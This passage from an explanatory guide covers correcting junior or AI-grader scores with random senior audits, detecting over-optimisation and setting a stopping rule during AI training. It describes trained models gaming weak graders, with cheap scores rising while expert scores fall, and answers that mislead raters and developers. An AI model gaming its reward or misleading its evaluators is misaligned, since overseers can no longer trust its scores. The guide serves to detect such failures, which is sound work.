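### Correcting the average

Random audits can also correct the juniors' average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of a method that survey statisticians call the difference estimator:

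corrected average = juniors' average on all reports − average of (junior score − senior score) on the audited reports.

Suppose juniors rate 1,000 reports on a ten-point scale and seniors also rate a random 60 of them. The juniors' ratings average 6.8 overall, and on those 60 reports they average 0.9 points higher than the seniors' ratings. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected average of 5.9.

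How precise this is depends on how much the scores vary. If junior scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 and the differences between junior and senior scores have one of 1.0, the variance of the corrected average is

1.0² ÷ 60 + 1.4² ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0186.

This gives a margin of error of about 0.27 points. If senior scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, an average of senior ratings alone would need

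1.5² ÷ 0.0186 ≈ 121

of them to be as precise. The 1,000 junior ratings have thus roughly doubled the value of the 60 senior ones. (The formula treats the two sets of reports as separate samples. Here the 60 are among the 1,000, which makes the result very slightly better.)

The three standard deviations in this example imply a correlation of 0.76 between junior and senior ratings, which is unusually high. At the correlation of 0.35 used in an earlier example, the 60 audits would be only as informative as about 47 senior ratings, so the laboratory would do better to ignore the junior ratings.

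Giving the junior scores less weight avoids that loss. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) derives the best weight for comparing two translation systems. With that weight, the cheap scores can't make the estimate less precise, provided there are enough audits to estimate the weight well. When there are many cheap scores, the share of expert ratings saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the cheap and expert scores (for translation systems, between the differences in the two systems' scores). The same algebra gives the best weight for a single average. With it, the 60 audits are worth about 133 senior ratings instead of 121 when the correlation is 0.76. When the correlation is 0.35, they are worth about 68, so the 1,000 junior ratings add the equivalent of eight senior ones.

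The method corrects the average junior score but can't guarantee that the score for any one report is accurate. Subtracting 0.9 from every junior score would still leave about one report in 20 two or more points away from the senior's score, and the calculation doesn't identify which reports those are.

Correcting the average doesn't fix the reward either. Group-relative scoring ignores a constant shift, so the AI system would learn the same thing as from the uncorrected scores. A laboratory can use the corrected average to check whether the research is improving, but if it isn't, someone has to retrain the grader or the junior raters.

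The correction also goes out of date during training. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction based on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. Because training changes the model, each saved version (checkpoint) needs its own audit.

### Signs of failure

The clearest warning sign is that scores from junior raters keep rising while scores from senior audits stall or fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern with two AI graders in *Rubric Dropout*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward on medical questions, and a stronger model that cost 20 times as much graded a separate set of answers every 20 training steps. The score given by the stronger model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score given by GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%.

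A gap between two raters' scores may only mean that one rater is harsher. Yang and colleagues therefore look for scores that move apart, because a constant difference in harshness can't make one score fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that the stronger grader's errors could also change as the model changes, which would make the movement harder to interpret.

The decline slowed when a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria were ignored at each step, so that the model could not rely on any one of them. On science questions, this raised the stronger grader's late scores by up to seven points, but they still fell well below their peak. A laboratory could vary its juniors' checklist in a similar way, as long as everyone rating answers to the same task uses the same items.

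Separate scores for each criterion can reveal problems that an overall score hides. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the weak grader's scores for the cost and effort efficiency of research plans rose during training, while a stronger grader's fell. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge around step 120, so the researchers used the version from step 100. When 25 human experts compared its plans with the original model's, they preferred the new plans overall but found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons, which suggests that the stronger grader was right. The experts never saw plans from later in training, so the study doesn't show how much stopping early helped.

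A good correlation between substitute and expert scores does not guarantee that training on the substitute's scores will improve the expert's. Ye and Benton sometimes found a positive correlation while the expert's scores were already falling. A junior who passes an agreement test before training could therefore be a poor source of reward later.

### A stopping rule

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so a laboratory should choose its stopping rule before training starts. In their experiments with improved instructions, they checked about 100 expert judgements every 50 steps and updated the grader if the expert's average had dropped by at least one standard deviation. The rule below is stricter because a stall also triggers it. It uses the standard deviations from the worked example, and nobody has tested it.

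1. Before training, juniors rate the model's work on a fixed set of tasks that training will not use, and seniors rate a random 60 of the same items. Record the gap between junior and senior scores.
2. Repeat this at every checkpoint with new work on the same tasks. Raters should not know which checkpoint the work came from.
3. Pause if the gap is more than 0.3 points wider than at the start and the corrected average is no higher than at the previous checkpoint. The second condition matters because juniors may become more generous while the research is still improving.
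4. During a pause, seniors rate 60 more items. If both conditions still hold with all 120, return to the checkpoint with the highest corrected average.
5. Collect written senior feedback on the newest work, including the items that juniors liked and seniors did not. Retrain the grader and the juniors on it, then resume.
6. Stop for good when two updates in a row bring no improvement, and have seniors who took no part in the audits judge the final version.

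With 60 audits at each of two checkpoints, the change in the gap has a standard error of

√(1.0² ÷ 60 + 1.0² ÷ 60) ≈ 0.18 points.

Chance alone would therefore widen the measured gap by more than the 0.3-point limit about 5% of the time. If the gap really widened by half a point, the measured change would exceed the limit about 86% of the time. At six minutes per item, each audit takes six hours of senior experts' time, so auditing ten checkpoints would take 60 hours, not counting pauses or written feedback.

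The rule fails if the AI system learns to exploit something that seniors also miss, because junior and senior scores then rise together. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that developers who spot-check a model's work are human too, so the answers that mislead raters can also mislead them. The laboratory should therefore, at some checkpoints, carry out a few of the highest-rated plans and rerun the experiments behind a few of the highest-rated reports.
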